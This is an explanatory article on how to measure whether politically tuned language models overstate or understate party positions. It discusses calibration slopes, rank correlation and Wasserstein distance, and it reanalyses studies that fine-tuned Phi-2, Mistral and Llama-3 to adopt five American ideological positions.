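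A model with a slope near 1 can still shift everyone's answers in the same direction. On the effects of immigration, GPT-5-mini had a slope of 1.10, but its average answer was 0.73 human standard deviations from the real average. When Suchecki and Florès removed each question's average error, GPT-5-mini's mean squared distance from the expected answers fell from 0.773 to 0.434, in units of human variance, so a large part of its error came from these average shifts. Such shifts are easier to correct than a slope that differs from question to question.

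### Why the right order is not enough

Rank correlation compares only the order of the parties. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of parties and d is the difference between a party's rank in the reference and its rank in the model's results. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The table compares the model in the example with three others that make different errors about the same parties, at 2, 4, 6 and 8.

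| Model's positions | Error | Mean outward error | Mean plain error | Slope | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3.5, 7, 9.5 | Overstates every party | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | Understates every party | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3, 5, 7, 9 | Places every party one point too far right | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 6, 4, 8 | Swaps the two moderate parties | −1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

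Three of the four models have a perfect rank correlation, including one that widens the political spectrum and one that halves its width. Wrong-side cases need a separate count because the model that swaps the moderate parties has the same mean outward error as the one that understates every party.

Ordinary correlation has much the same weakness. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026), a language model's scores for Swiss members of parliament have a correlation of 0.963 with scores based on their votes. That high correlation does not reveal that the model generally placed members of the Green bloc further left than their votes did, or that it placed Social Democrats too far right. Some of the Green error may come from the vote-based scores, since the Greens sometimes voted nearer the centre to strengthen their alliances.

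### Order and level in Japanese and Korean manifestos

Attia and Chudziak's manifesto experiment shows that, for real parties, accuracy on order can differ from accuracy on level. They chose four parties from Japan's 2021 election, four from South Korea's 2020 election, and ten policy issues coded by the Manifesto Project. They sorted the share of each manifesto devoted to an issue into four levels: below 1% ("not a stated priority"), 1–5%, 5–10% and above 10% ("core priority"). The seven models were Command-A, Mistral Large, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. None had been fine-tuned for politics, and none could look anything up.

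Each model answered 80 questions about how much a party emphasised an issue and 20 about which of a country's four parties emphasised an issue most and least. Each question was asked in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't copy an earlier answer. Attia and Chudziak left one issue, "economic goals", out of the main results. The Manifesto Project uses that category for statements that fit nowhere more specific, so parties with detailed economic programmes score low on it, but the models confidently rated it a core priority for those parties.

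They compared each result with the best score available from giving the same answer every time.

| Task | Models' accuracy | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party on the right level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level of the right one | 58.8% | 80.7% |

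The models scored about 58% both at naming the party with the most emphasis and at placing a party within one level. Always giving the same answer would score less than half that on the first task but far more on the second. An accuracy figure means little without this comparison. This also applies to a politically tuned model, because a model that always agrees will score well if most of a party's reference answers are "agree".

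Models that tend to rate emphasis too high can still put the parties in the right order. To test this, Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the levels that each model had assigned in its separate answers. In the 36 cases where those levels singled out one party, it was the right one 52.8% of the time, although only 24.3% of the levels were correct. Direct comparison was only slightly more accurate on the same cases, at 60.0%. The models had mostly rated all the parties too high together, much like the model in the earlier table that placed every party one point too far right.

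When the prompt included the coded levels, placement accuracy rose to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale and the scoring could identify correct answers. Missing knowledge is therefore the most likely explanation for the wrong levels, but a model might also estimate roughly how much a party cares about welfare and still misplace the boundary between 5% and 10%. A finer scale would help to separate the two explanations, but Attia and Chudziak did not try one.

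A developer can easily run the same test on a politically tuned model by writing the party's real position into the prompt and checking whether the model repeats it correctly. If it can't, the question format or the scoring is at fault, and the errors measured without the position in the prompt are weak evidence about calibration.

Attia and Chudziak also checked whether the models contradicted themselves. They counted how often the party a model named in a comparison was also the party it rated highest when placing each one separately. The result depended heavily on how they extracted the model's choice from its reply. When each model ended its reply with a labelled line stating its choice, the comparison and the placements agreed in 86.2% of cases. When a program instead searched prose for a word such as "most" and took the nearest party name, they agreed in 58.0%. In 24.6% of replies,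 the program picked the same party as having both the most and the least emphasis, which is impossible. Placement accuracy hardly changed between the two methods, so most of the apparent contradiction came from the program. A researcher who scores free text this way could easily mistake extraction errors for an unstable political position.

Because the study measures emphasis and not stance, the inflated levels don't imply that models overstate how left-wing or right-wing parties are. Attia and Chudziak cite Caliskan and colleagues (2025), who found that models' estimates of party positions were less extreme than those of human coders. The self-consistency result also rests on only 80 cases, with a confidence interval from 77.0% to 92.1%. But the finding that models can get the order right and the level wrong is strong, since it held under both exact and more lenient scoring.

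### Disagreement within a group

Apart from the z-score, all the measures so far reduce a party to one number. Suppose a party's voters rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a model rates it many times on their behalf.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 5% | 10% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 3.65 |
| Model | 0% | 0% | 35% | 65% | 0% | 3.65 |

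The means are identical, so the outward error is zero. But the model's answers leave out the positions of the 15% of voters who disagree and the 25% who agree strongly, and the standard deviation falls from 1.11 to 0.48.

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, captures this loss. It is the smallest amount of moving needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one step costs 1. On an ordered scale with K options, it is

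W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1,

where F(k) is the share of voters who chose option k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the model. The voters' cumulative shares are 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.75, and the model's are 0, 0, 0.35 and 1. The differences are 0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25, and they add up to 0.5. On average, then, each answer has to move half a step.

Researchers often divide W by its largest possible value, K − 1, to combine questions with different numbers of options. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), an early use of the distance for language models, turns the result into a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. The example would score a high 0.875, even though the model leaves out the views of two fifths of the voters.

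The distance doesn't show in which direction a model is wrong. Another model whose answers divided 0, 5, 20, 30 and 45% would also be 0.5 away from the voters, but its mean would be 4.15. That model overstates how much the voters agree with the position, while the model in the table understates how much they disagree with each other. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) separate these errors in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* by reporting the differences in means and standard deviations alongside the distance. They tested GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions from a large American survey. When the model answered repeatedly as a member of a group, the standard deviation was on average 0.423 too low. When they asked it to state the group's distribution of answers, the standard deviation was only 0.042 too high.

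A variant of the distance can be divided into parts. Squaring the distance that each answer moves gives the 2-Wasserstein distance, and *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses an exact decomposition of its square:

W₂² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + shape.

In the five-point example, the difference in means contributes nothing to the total of 0.60, the difference in standard deviations contributes 0.40, and shape contributes 0.20. Stretching the model's answers around their mean could remove the 0.40 but not the 0.20, because it cannot separate voters to whom the model gives the same answer. In three of the four datasets in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, shape accounted for a median of 29% to 33% of the squared distance, a share that a developer could not remove by rescaling the model's answers.

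Models that understate disagreement within groups often exaggerate the differences between them. In the study by Suchecki and Florès, differences between people's profiles accounted for 19% of the variation in real answers. In the models' answers, those differences equaled 62% of the same human variation for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Real people with the same profile disagree, but the models gave them all much the same opinion. Repeating the questions restored only about 12% of the missing individual variation, so asking a model more times won't fix the problem.

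*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Olmo families. The models answered 59 survey questions on economics as Democrats, Republicans, very conservative people and members of three other groups. The differences between groups were about twice as large as in the real survey, while the answers within each group were repetitive. In the corresponding base models, the differences were about 70% of their real size, and their pattern across groups was closer to the survey's. A developer who saw only the exaggerated differences might try to pull the groups together, which would not restore the missing variety within each one.

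### How much distance chance produces

A Wasserstein distance is never negative, so random differences between two samples add up instead of cancelling out. Even two samples from the same population will almost always be some distance apart. For the voters in the five-point example, two samples of 30 people would differ by about 0.3 on average, and two samples of 1,000 by about 0.05. A distance of 0.5 is therefore much weaker evidence of a real difference with 30 voters and 30 model answers than with 1,000 of each.

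Many researchers resample their data to put a confidence interval around the distance. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, redraws the human answers 1,000 times, since a group of 15 respondents gives a less stable result than a group of 350. The interval shows how much the estimate varies, but it doesn't remove the upward bias, as Hung explains in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026). The resampled data start from the same accidental differences and add new ones.

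Hung proposes a permutation test instead. The researcher pools the voters' and the model's answers, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates the distance between the groups. Repeating this many times shows what distances chance alone would produce. If the observed distance is larger than nearly all of them, the model's distribution really does differ from the voters'. The test doesn't correct the estimated size of the difference, so small groups of voters remain a problem even when the model can supply unlimited answers. With 30 voters, a model that perfectly reproduced the whole electorate's distribution would still appear to be about 0.2 away from it.

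## The five-position experiment on Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3

In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tuned three small language models to represent five positions: Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right. They scored the models alongside members of the US Congress. The paper is the published version of their preprint on ideological manipulation.

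The paper misstates the direction of some of its results. Its figures show that prompting alone tended to overstate positions and fine-tuning alone more often understated them.

### From co-sponsored bills to five groups

The scale comes from GovTrack, a website that follows the work of Congress. Its ideology score depends only on who introduced each bill and who co-sponsored it, meaning who signed on as a supporter. The calculation ignores what the bills say and which party the members belong to. Paschalides and colleagues followed GovTrack's method:

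1. Collect four to six years of sponsorship records.
2. Build a square matrix P with one row and one column per member. The entry P[i, j] is the number of times member i co-sponsored a bill introduced by member j, and P[i, i] is the number of bills that i introduced.
3. Split the matrix by singular value decomposition, P = U·S·Vᵀ. This technique finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in the matrix and gives each member a value on each pattern.
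4. Take the members' values on the second pattern as their ideology scores. The strongest pattern mostly reflects how active members are, and the second usually separates left from right.

The scores run from 0 to 1, and the outermost senators set the ends of the scale, so 0.5 does not represent a neutral policy. In the early 2017 Senate scores that *Ideology Analysis of Members of Congress* (2017) copied from GovTrack, Elizabeth Warren has exactly 0 and Jim Inhofe exactly 1.

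The method also needs a lot of data. In that 2017 list, Kamala Harris, then a new senator who had co-sponsored 12 bills and introduced none, scored 0.46, close to the middle. With the longer record that Paschalides and colleagues used, she scored 0.0662. GovTrack's *2019 Report Cards* (2020) warn that scores fluctuate considerably over time. They omit the score of any member who introduced fewer than 10 bills, so a language model, which introduces none, would not qualify for one.

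GovTrack later deleted all its report cards for 2019. Its founder, Joshua Tauberer, told Lead Stories that one year of data was too little for a reliable portrait (*GovTrack Did Not Delete Only Kamala Harris' 2019 Report Card*, 2024). Paschalides and colleagues cite Harris's rank among the most left-wing senators as a check on their scores. That check still holds, because the 2020 report card, which covers two years, ranked her the second most liberal senator.

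The five groups came from k-means clustering of the ideology scores of 447 politicians. The algorithm starts with five provisional averages, assigns each politician to the nearest one, recalculates the averages and repeats until nothing changes. The groups agreed well with GovTrack's own labels, scoring 0.82 on a measure where 1 is perfect. However, GovTrack's labels, such as "progressive Democrat", closely follow the same ideology scores, so the agreement shows that the two sets of cut-offs are similar but doesn't show that American politics really divides into these five groups.

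### Training data and training stages

Paschalides and colleagues collected 250,760 statements by politicians on 65 topics from OnTheIssues, a website that compiles politicians' views from speeches, posts, newspapers and press releases. They gave each statement the label of the politician who made it, so a cautious remark by a Progressive-Left senator still counted as Progressive-Left.

Many of the statements were too neutral to serve as opinions, so OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote them in the first person with a clear stance. GPT-4 then wrote a matching question for each. "Abolish the death penalty" became "I believe the death penalty should be abolished", in answer to "What is your stance on the death penalty?" The rewriting changed little in this case, but it may have made guarded statements firmer elsewhere.

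These questions and answers supplied one of four training tasks.

| Task | What the model practises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Answering a policy question from the chosen position | 2,093 (Center) to 6,843 (Progressive-Left) |
| Manifesto completion | Filling in missing words in political sentences | 819 left, 800 centre, 718 right |
| Statement ranking | Putting five statements in order of agreement | 1,275 to 1,300 per position |
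| Bill comprehension | Listing the subjects that a bill covers | 3,264 bills |

The left and right manifesto sentences came from the Democratic and Republican parties. GPT-4o wrote the centrist ones, so the Center model learned partly from another language model's portrayal of centrism.

The ranking task required sets of five statements on the same subject, one from each position. A smaller language model estimated c, the probability that two statements contradict each other, and each set received the score

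score = Σ c(qᵢ, qⱼ) × wᵢⱼ, over all ten pairs of statements.

The weight w is −1 for neighbouring positions. For any other pair it is the number of steps between them, from 2 to 4. A set therefore scores well if a Progressive-Left statement contradicts a Conservative-Right one but not a Left-Wing one. The procedure started from a random set and replaced one statement at a time, keeping replacements that raised the score. In the 2,362 finished sets, the average contradiction probability was between 0.17 and 0.28 for neighbouring positions and 0.47 for the two ends of the spectrum.

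Training had two stages, both using LoRA. Paschalides and colleagues first trained general left, right and centre versions of each model on the manifesto sentences, the bills, and questions and answers. They then trained the left version further on position-specific answers and rankings, once for Progressive-Left and once for Left-Wing. In the same way, they trained the right version further for two positions and the centre version for one. This produced 15 tuned models, five from each starting model.

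The starting models were Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights), Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. All are small and several generations old. Every training prompt told the model that it had "a strong and unwavering political ideology" and must not compromise. This wording might itself encourage extreme answers.

The experiment had three conditions. In the *prompted* condition, the original model role-played a position named in the prompt. In the *tuned* condition, the fine-tuned model was not given a prompt naming its position. In the *combined* condition, the fine-tuned model also received the role-play prompt. The experiment did not include the original models without a named position, so it can compare the methods but can't show how far either one moved a model from its starting point.

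### Rankings and questionnaires

Paschalides and colleagues set aside 20% of the statement sets for the ranking test. The values they report for matching positions are apparently each model's rank correlation with the target ranking for its position. They describe the test as a comparison between models, but a model compared with itself would score 1, and these values are all well below that.

| Model | Condition | Progressive-Left | Left-Wing | Center | Right-Wing | Conservative-Right |
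|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Prompted | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Phi-2 | Tuned | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Phi-2 | Combined | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Mistral | Prompted | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Mistral | Tuned | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Mistral | Combined | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3 | Prompted | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
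| Llama-3 | Tuned | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3 | Combined | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

Fine-tuning brought Phi-2 and Mistral closer to the target ranking for every position. Llama-3 already matched the target rankings much better than the other two with a prompt alone, and fine-tuning lowered its average agreement from 0.57 to 0.50. Its agreement rose sharply for the Conservative-Right ranking but fell by nearly half for the Progressive-Left one.

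The test favours tuned models because the held-out sets came from the same politicians and the same selection procedure as the training sets. It also measures only order, not strength.

The questionnaires were the Political Compass and three similar tests, which measure the distance between the models but don't establish what that distance should be. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the gap between the Progressive-Left and Center models was 2.44 points with prompting and 7.38 after fine-tuning. On two shorter tests, Nolan's Test and the World's Smallest Political Quiz, the prompted models did not differ significantly, but the tuned ones differed clearly.

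The tuned models were less successful at distinguishing neighbouring positions on the same side. On the economic axis, the gap between Progressive-Left and Left-Wing grew only from 0.74 to about 1.03 points. The difference between Right-Wing and Conservative-Right changed from −0.44 to 1.88, so the two swapped places. Paschalides and colleagues treat this as an improvement, but they don't state which score they subtracted from which, and the original order may have been correct. None of these gaps was statistically significant.

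### The simulated co-sponsorship of 1,000 bills

To compare the models directly with politicians, Paschalides and colleagues asked each model whether it would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills. They gave it the bill's title, text, policy area and subjects, and the sponsor's party, then calculated an ideology score from its decisions.

Including the sponsor's party makes the test easier. A model that signed every Democratic bill regardless of its content would probably score among the Democrats. That score would be in the right direction but would show little about the model's views on policy.

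The main results give a z-score for each model but not the group averages and standard deviations behind it. Two results for the same position are enough to recover both. For Right-Wing, tuned Phi-2 scored 0.7813 with a z-score of 2.337, and tuned Llama-3 scored 0.6251 with a z-score of −1.174. Therefore

standard deviation = (0.7813 − 0.6251) / (2.337 + 1.174) = 0.0445

average = 0.7813 − 2.337 × 0.0445 = 0.677.

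The same calculation works for the other positions. The table gives each model's ideology score, with its published z-score in brackets.

| | Progressive-Left | Left-Wing | Center | Right-Wing | Conservative-Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real members' average, recovered** | 0.162 | 0.310 | 0.449 | 0.677 | 0.819 |
| Phi-2, prompted | 0.148 (−0.24) | 0.249 (−1.51) | 0.461 (0.32) | 0.739 (1.40) | 0.868 (0.91) |
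| Phi-2, tuned | 0.238 (1.32) | 0.361 (1.25) | 0.465 (0.43) | 0.781 (2.34) | 0.883 (1.18) |
| Phi-2, combined | 0.206 (0.76) | 0.329 (0.47) | 0.464 (0.38) | 0.790 (2.53) | 0.882 (1.18) |
| Mistral, prompted | 0.121 (−0.71) | 0.201 (−2.67) | 0.426 (−0.47) | 0.754 (1.72) | 0.882 (1.18) |
| Mistral, tuned | 0.227 (1.12) | 0.337 (0.66) | 0.504 (1.29) | 0.720 (0.96) | 0.789 (−0.55) |
| Mistral, combined | 0.155 (−0.13) | 0.275 (−0.86) | 0.479 (0.71) | 0.790 (2.54) | 0.878 (1.10) |
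| Llama-3, prompted | 0.111 (−0.92) | 0.222 (−2.33) | 0.376 (−1.71) | 0.785 (2.44) | 0.870 (0.96) |
| Llama-3, tuned | 0.263 (1.74) | 0.277 (−0.81) | 0.461 (0.33) | 0.625 (−1.17) | 0.793 (−0.48) |
| Llama-3, combined | 0.264 (1.77) | 0.277 (−0.82) | 0.463 (0.37) | 0.614 (−1.41) | 0.786 (−0.61) |

### Which positions the models overstated

For the two left-wing positions, a negative z-score means overstatement, and for the two right-wing positions a positive one does.

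Tuned Llama-3 understated the extremity of the Progressive-Left and Right-Wing positions, although Paschalides and colleagues write that the model overestimates it. Its Progressive-Left model scored 0.263 against a real average of 0.162, which places it further right, and its Right-Wing model scored 0.625 against 0.677, which places it further left. Both are therefore closer to the middle than the real positions. The researchers seem to have treated a large z-score as a sign of extremity whatever its direction.

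The paper makes a different mistake about the Center position. It presents Phi-2's change from a z-score of 0.275 to 0.375 as closer alignment, but the larger value is further from the average. (These figures are from the paper's text, and its results table gives slightly different ones.) It also describes tuned Mistral's Center result as a substantial improvement, although the z-score moved further from the average, from −0.47 to 1.29.

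Models did overstate positions elsewhere in the table, most clearly the Right-Wing position. Tuned Phi-2 had a z-score of 2.34 for it, and Mistral with both tuning and a prompt had 2.54. With prompting alone, all three models overstated the Left-Wing position, with z-scores from −1.51 to −2.67.

Prompting alone overstated all four positions outside the centre in all three models, or 12 results out of 12. Fine-tuning alone overstated four and understated eight, including the Progressive-Left position in every model. The combined condition overstated seven and understated five.

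Fine-tuning did not consistently outperform prompting by the criterion Paschalides and colleagues set, a z-score between −1 and 1, although they conclude that it did. Seven of 15 results met the criterion with prompting alone, seven with fine-tuning alone and nine with both. Replacing prompting with fine-tuning did reduce the average absolute z-score, from 1.30 to 1.04. That improvement came from Mistral and Llama-3, while Phi-2's average rose from 0.87 to 1.30.

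The published table makes tuning look better because its ticks for a good match don't follow the stated rule. Of the 45 results, 33 have a tick, but only 23 have a z-score between −1 and 1. Llama-3's combined Right-Wing result has a tick at −1.41, while Phi-2's prompted Right-Wing result has a cross at 1.40.

The ticks do fit a much more lenient rule than the stated one, based on percentile ranks. Every result between the 15th and 96th percentiles of the real group has a tick, and every result outside the 2nd to 98th has a cross. Tuned Phi-2 has a tick for Progressive-Left even though it is more moderate than 96% of that group's real members. Tuning gets 13 ticks and prompting gets 8, but this large advantage disappears under the stated rule.

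### Two different averages for the same politicians

The sizes of these errors depend on the averages for real members, and the appendix gives different ones. For Right-Wing, it lists an average of 0.6905 and a standard deviation of 0.0854, nearly twice the value recovered from the z-scores. With those figures, tuned Phi-2's z-score becomes

(0.7813 − 0.6905) / 0.0854 = 1.06.

For Progressive-Left, the appendix lists 0.1139 and 0.0448, so tuned Llama-3's z-score becomes

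(0.2625 − 0.1139) / 0.0448 = 3.32.

One overstatement that looked serious has almost disappeared, and an understatement has almost doubled. The next table gives the same comparison for the most important results. It omits Conservative-Right because the appendix lists no figures for it.

| Position | Model and condition | Published z-score | z-score with the appendix figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-Left | Phi-2, tuned | 1.32 | 2.77 |
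| Progressive-Left | Mistral, tuned | 1.12 | 2.52 |
| Progressive-Left | Llama-3, tuned | 1.74 | 3.32 |
| Left-Wing | Phi-2, prompted | −1.51 | 0.06 |
| Left-Wing | Mistral, prompted | −2.67 | −0.91 |
| Left-Wing | Llama-3, prompted | −2.33 | −0.49 |
| Right-Wing | Phi-2, tuned | 2.34 | 1.06 |
| Right-Wing | Mistral, combined | 2.54 | 1.17 |
| Right-Wing | Llama-3, tuned | −1.17 | −0.77 |

The Progressive-Left and Right-Wing errors in this table have the same direction with either set of figures. The Left-Wing results are much less certain, because the appendix gives that group an average of 0.2456 instead of 0.310. With the appendix figure, all three prompted models are within one standard deviation of the average, and Phi-2 is almost exactly at it.

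The figures behind the published z-scores are more credible than those in the appendix. K-means places the border between two neighbouring groups halfway between their averages, so the recovered averages put the borders at about 0.24, 0.38, 0.56 and 0.75. The percentile ranks are consistent with these borders. They imply, for example, that no real Right-Wing member scored above 0.754 and no real Left-Wing member scored below 0.222.

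The appendix figures are hard to reconcile with the clustering. The group averages would confine the Center group to scores between 0.35 and 0.57. With an average of 0.4521, the group's standard deviation could then be at most 0.111, and only if every score were at one of the two limits. The appendix gives 0.1069, which is implausibly close to that maximum. Perhaps the appendix covers a different period or a different set of politicians.

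The published chart of the five groups uses cut-offs of 0.22, 0.39, 0.64 and 0.85, which fit neither set of averages. The Mistral and Llama-3 models tuned to Conservative-Right score 0.789 and 0.793, which would put them in the Right-Wing group by those cut-offs, yet both are marked as matching Conservative-Right. The individual politicians' scores have not been published with their groups, so for now readers can rely on the direction of the larger errors more than on their size.

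### Whether fine-tuning widened the spectrum

A calibration slope uses only the group averages, so the doubtful standard deviations don't affect it. Fitting each model's five scores against the recovered averages gives these slopes:

| | Phi-2 | Mistral | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Tuned | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Combined | 1.09 | 1.17 | 0.82 |

Prompting stretched the spectrum in all three models, with slopes above 1. Tuning gave each model a lower slope than prompting did, and left Mistral and Llama-3 with a spectrum narrower than the real one. The appendix averages, which cover only four positions, give lower slopes but show the same pattern: 1.04, 1.11 and 1.15 for prompting, and 0.91, 0.85 and 0.67 for tuning.

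Llama-3's slope is low partly because tuning gave its two left-wing models almost the same score. They scored 0.263 and 0.277, a gap of 0.014, whereas the real groups are 0.148 apart. Paschalides and colleagues report that tuning generally made these two positions harder to distinguish, but in Phi-2 and Mistral the gap grew.

They also conclude that adding a prompt to a tuned model makes little difference. This is true of Llama-3, but in Mistral the prompt raised the Right-Wing score from 0.720 to 0.790 and the Conservative-Right score from 0.789 to 0.878, enough to change the spectrum from narrowed to stretched. A developer who tunes a model and also names its ideology in the prompt could reintroduce the overstatement that tuning had removed.

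Some of the apparent moderation may come from how many bills the models signed rather than which ones. The appendix lists each model's value on the first pattern in the matrix, which mostly reflects activity. Real Progressive-Left members average 0.68. Llama-3's Progressive-Left model scored 1.00 when prompted but only 0.31 after tuning, which suggests that the tuned model signed few bills. Harris's early score shows that a short record can place a progressive politician near the middle, so the tuned model may be less moderate than it looks. This explanation doesn't apply to Llama-3's Right-Wing model, whose activity was well above the real average.

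Too much activity can also produce a misleading match. Phi-2's Center model had the maximum activity value, 1.00, in all three conditions, while real Center members averaged 0.44. Its ideology score hardly changed, from 0.461 to 0.465. A model that agreed to co-sponsor nearly every bill from both parties would probably get about the same score. The share of Democratic and Republican bills that each model signed would show whether this happened, but the published results don't include it.

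Paschalides and colleagues say they made multiple runs to check consistency, but they don't report the individual results or error bars. Another training run on the same data might give a somewhat different score, and the paper doesn't show how different. The change in Phi-2's slope from 1.15 to 1.03 could easily be random variation between runs. The evidence that tuning narrows the spectrum compared with prompting is stronger, because the slope fell in all three models and with both sets of averages.

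## Comparing model families

In the five-position experiment, fine-tuned Llama-3 produced a narrower political spectrum than the real one, making politicians look too moderate, while fine-tuned Phi-2 did not. This doesn't establish a difference between the Llama and Phi families, because Phi-2 is only about a third the size of Llama-3 8B and another training run might have given a different result. Most published comparisons of model families have similar problems.

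### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison changes only the model family, which is difficult because a model's name may not show which family it belongs to. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* notes that Zephyr 7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. The models labelled DeepSeek in *Whose Side Are You On?* are Qwen models that the company DeepSeek trained further, so comparing them with Qwen is partly a comparison within one family.

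The models should also be about the same size. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of seven models in 14 languages, the larger models leaned further towards the libertarian left. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) scored four untuned models on Political Compass questions, and Qwen was further from zero among the small models but Llama was among the larger ones. At 3 billion weights, Qwen 2.5 scored −0.47 and Llama 3.2 scored −0.14. At 7 to 8 billion, Qwen 2.5 scored −0.40 and Llama 3.1 scored −0.63. The Llama version changed along with the size, so either could explain the reversal. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* covers both possibilities by pairing small and large models from the same family and adding Llama 3.3 70B to show what a new version changes at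 the same size.

Every family should receive the same training examples and method. But identical settings aren't always fair, since a learning rate that suits one model may be too high for another. A developer can choose the rate separately for each family, based on how well the model predicts held-out text and not on its political scores.

To compare model families, the questions need the same wording, language and role. *Clash of Languages* (2026) covers 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, and locates the neutral point of each model's political writing. Differences involving language accounted for five times as much systematic variation as differences involving the model. The assigned role can also change how models rank. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), whose 2026 version covers 43 models, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked the models to vote on bills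 as members of Congress and to answer a survey as ordinary voters. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a member of Congress and among the most liberal as a voter, and the reverse was true of Phi 3.5 MoE.

Comparisons of model families should report refusals. Ten of the 43 models took a position on fewer than half of the survey questions under at least one wording of the prompt. Kamal and colleagues planned 2,880 Political Compass tests but discarded 187 because a fine-tuned model left at least one question unanswered. If one family refuses the most divisive questions more often than another, discarding incomplete tests makes their scores hard to compare.

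Developers also need to train a separate control copy for each family on non-political data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to favour coastal or southern sports teams gave different political answers from the original model, but the changes had no clear partisan direction. Some of the models' explanations were incoherent, so the new answers may have been noise. A family that loses coherence easily could look politically flexible for the same reason.

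Finally, a comparison needs several training runs per family because results vary with the seed, the number that determines the random starting values in the LoRA matrices and the order of the examples. Suppose a single run per family gives a slope of 1.20 for family A and 1.05 for family B. If repeated runs within a family have a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a gap of 0.15 could easily arise by chance. With five runs per family, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.06, and the same gap is reasonable evidence that the families differ.

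*Assert, don't describe* (2026) tests which features of a text change a model's stance on animal welfare. The experimenters trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on the same passages, with five seeds for every condition, producing 200 fine-tuned models. They used base models so that earlier chat training wouldn't affect the result, and they tested each model before fine-tuning. But the Mistral model is seven times the size of the Llama model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of family from the effect of size.

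### Llama and Mistral on the same partisan posts

The Truth Social and Reddit models that Brown University publicised in 2024 come from a project by Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the same data, using LoRA for both. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, prepared the data in three steps:

1. It discarded posts that didn't express the intended ideology.
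2. It wrote an instruction that each remaining post could answer.
3. It wrote one answer from the intended side and one from the opposing side.

This produced 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning examples for DPO, in addition to larger sets for ordinary fine-tuning.

In PoliTune, Agiza and colleagues repeatedly asked the models during training about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and their own ideology. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 (left) to 20 (right). The models also took the Political Compass test. Both families moved towards the intended side, which showed that one training method could work for both. But PoliTune charts each model's path without giving a numerical comparison, and it sets no real party as a target, so it can't show whether either family overstated its intended position.

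The training data may also have favoured Llama. Llama 3 70B generated the answers, so the text was probably close to what Llama 3 8B, a smaller model from the same family, would have written. Mistral had to learn an unfamiliar style as well as the political positions.

Korver and colleagues fine-tuned models for their audit using PoliTune's data and DPO method. They used multiple-choice questions on formal logic and logical fallacies to test how the training had affected the models' reasoning.

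| Model | Left-leaning version | Before fine-tuning | Right-leaning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.21% | 61.10% | 60.93% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.01% | 50.62% | 26.59% |

The right-leaning Mistral lost almost half of its accuracy and ended up close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, while the right-leaning Llama barely changed. Among the left-leaning versions, Llama lost more than Mistral (9.9 percentage points versus 5.6), so neither family was consistently more fragile. Korver and colleagues suspect the quality of the social media data. The damage may depend on the combination of family and dataset, or the right-leaning Mistral result may come from one bad training run. Each family has only one model per side, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

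A model that can no longer follow an argument may also answer political questions erratically, which can make it look moderate. A developer should therefore test a model family's reasoning before interpreting its political scores.

The audit also shows that a difference between families can depend on the method. Korver and colleagues had each model complete sentences about 40 invented Americans, each described once as liberal and once as conservative. They measured how much more favourably the model portrayed one group than the other, on a scale from −10 to 10. With role-play prompting, the gap between the left-leaning and right-leaning versions was 3.12 points for Llama and 5.75 for Mistral. After fine-tuning, the gaps were 1.50 and 1.75. A developer who compared the families by prompting would therefore greatly overestimate the difference between the tuned models.

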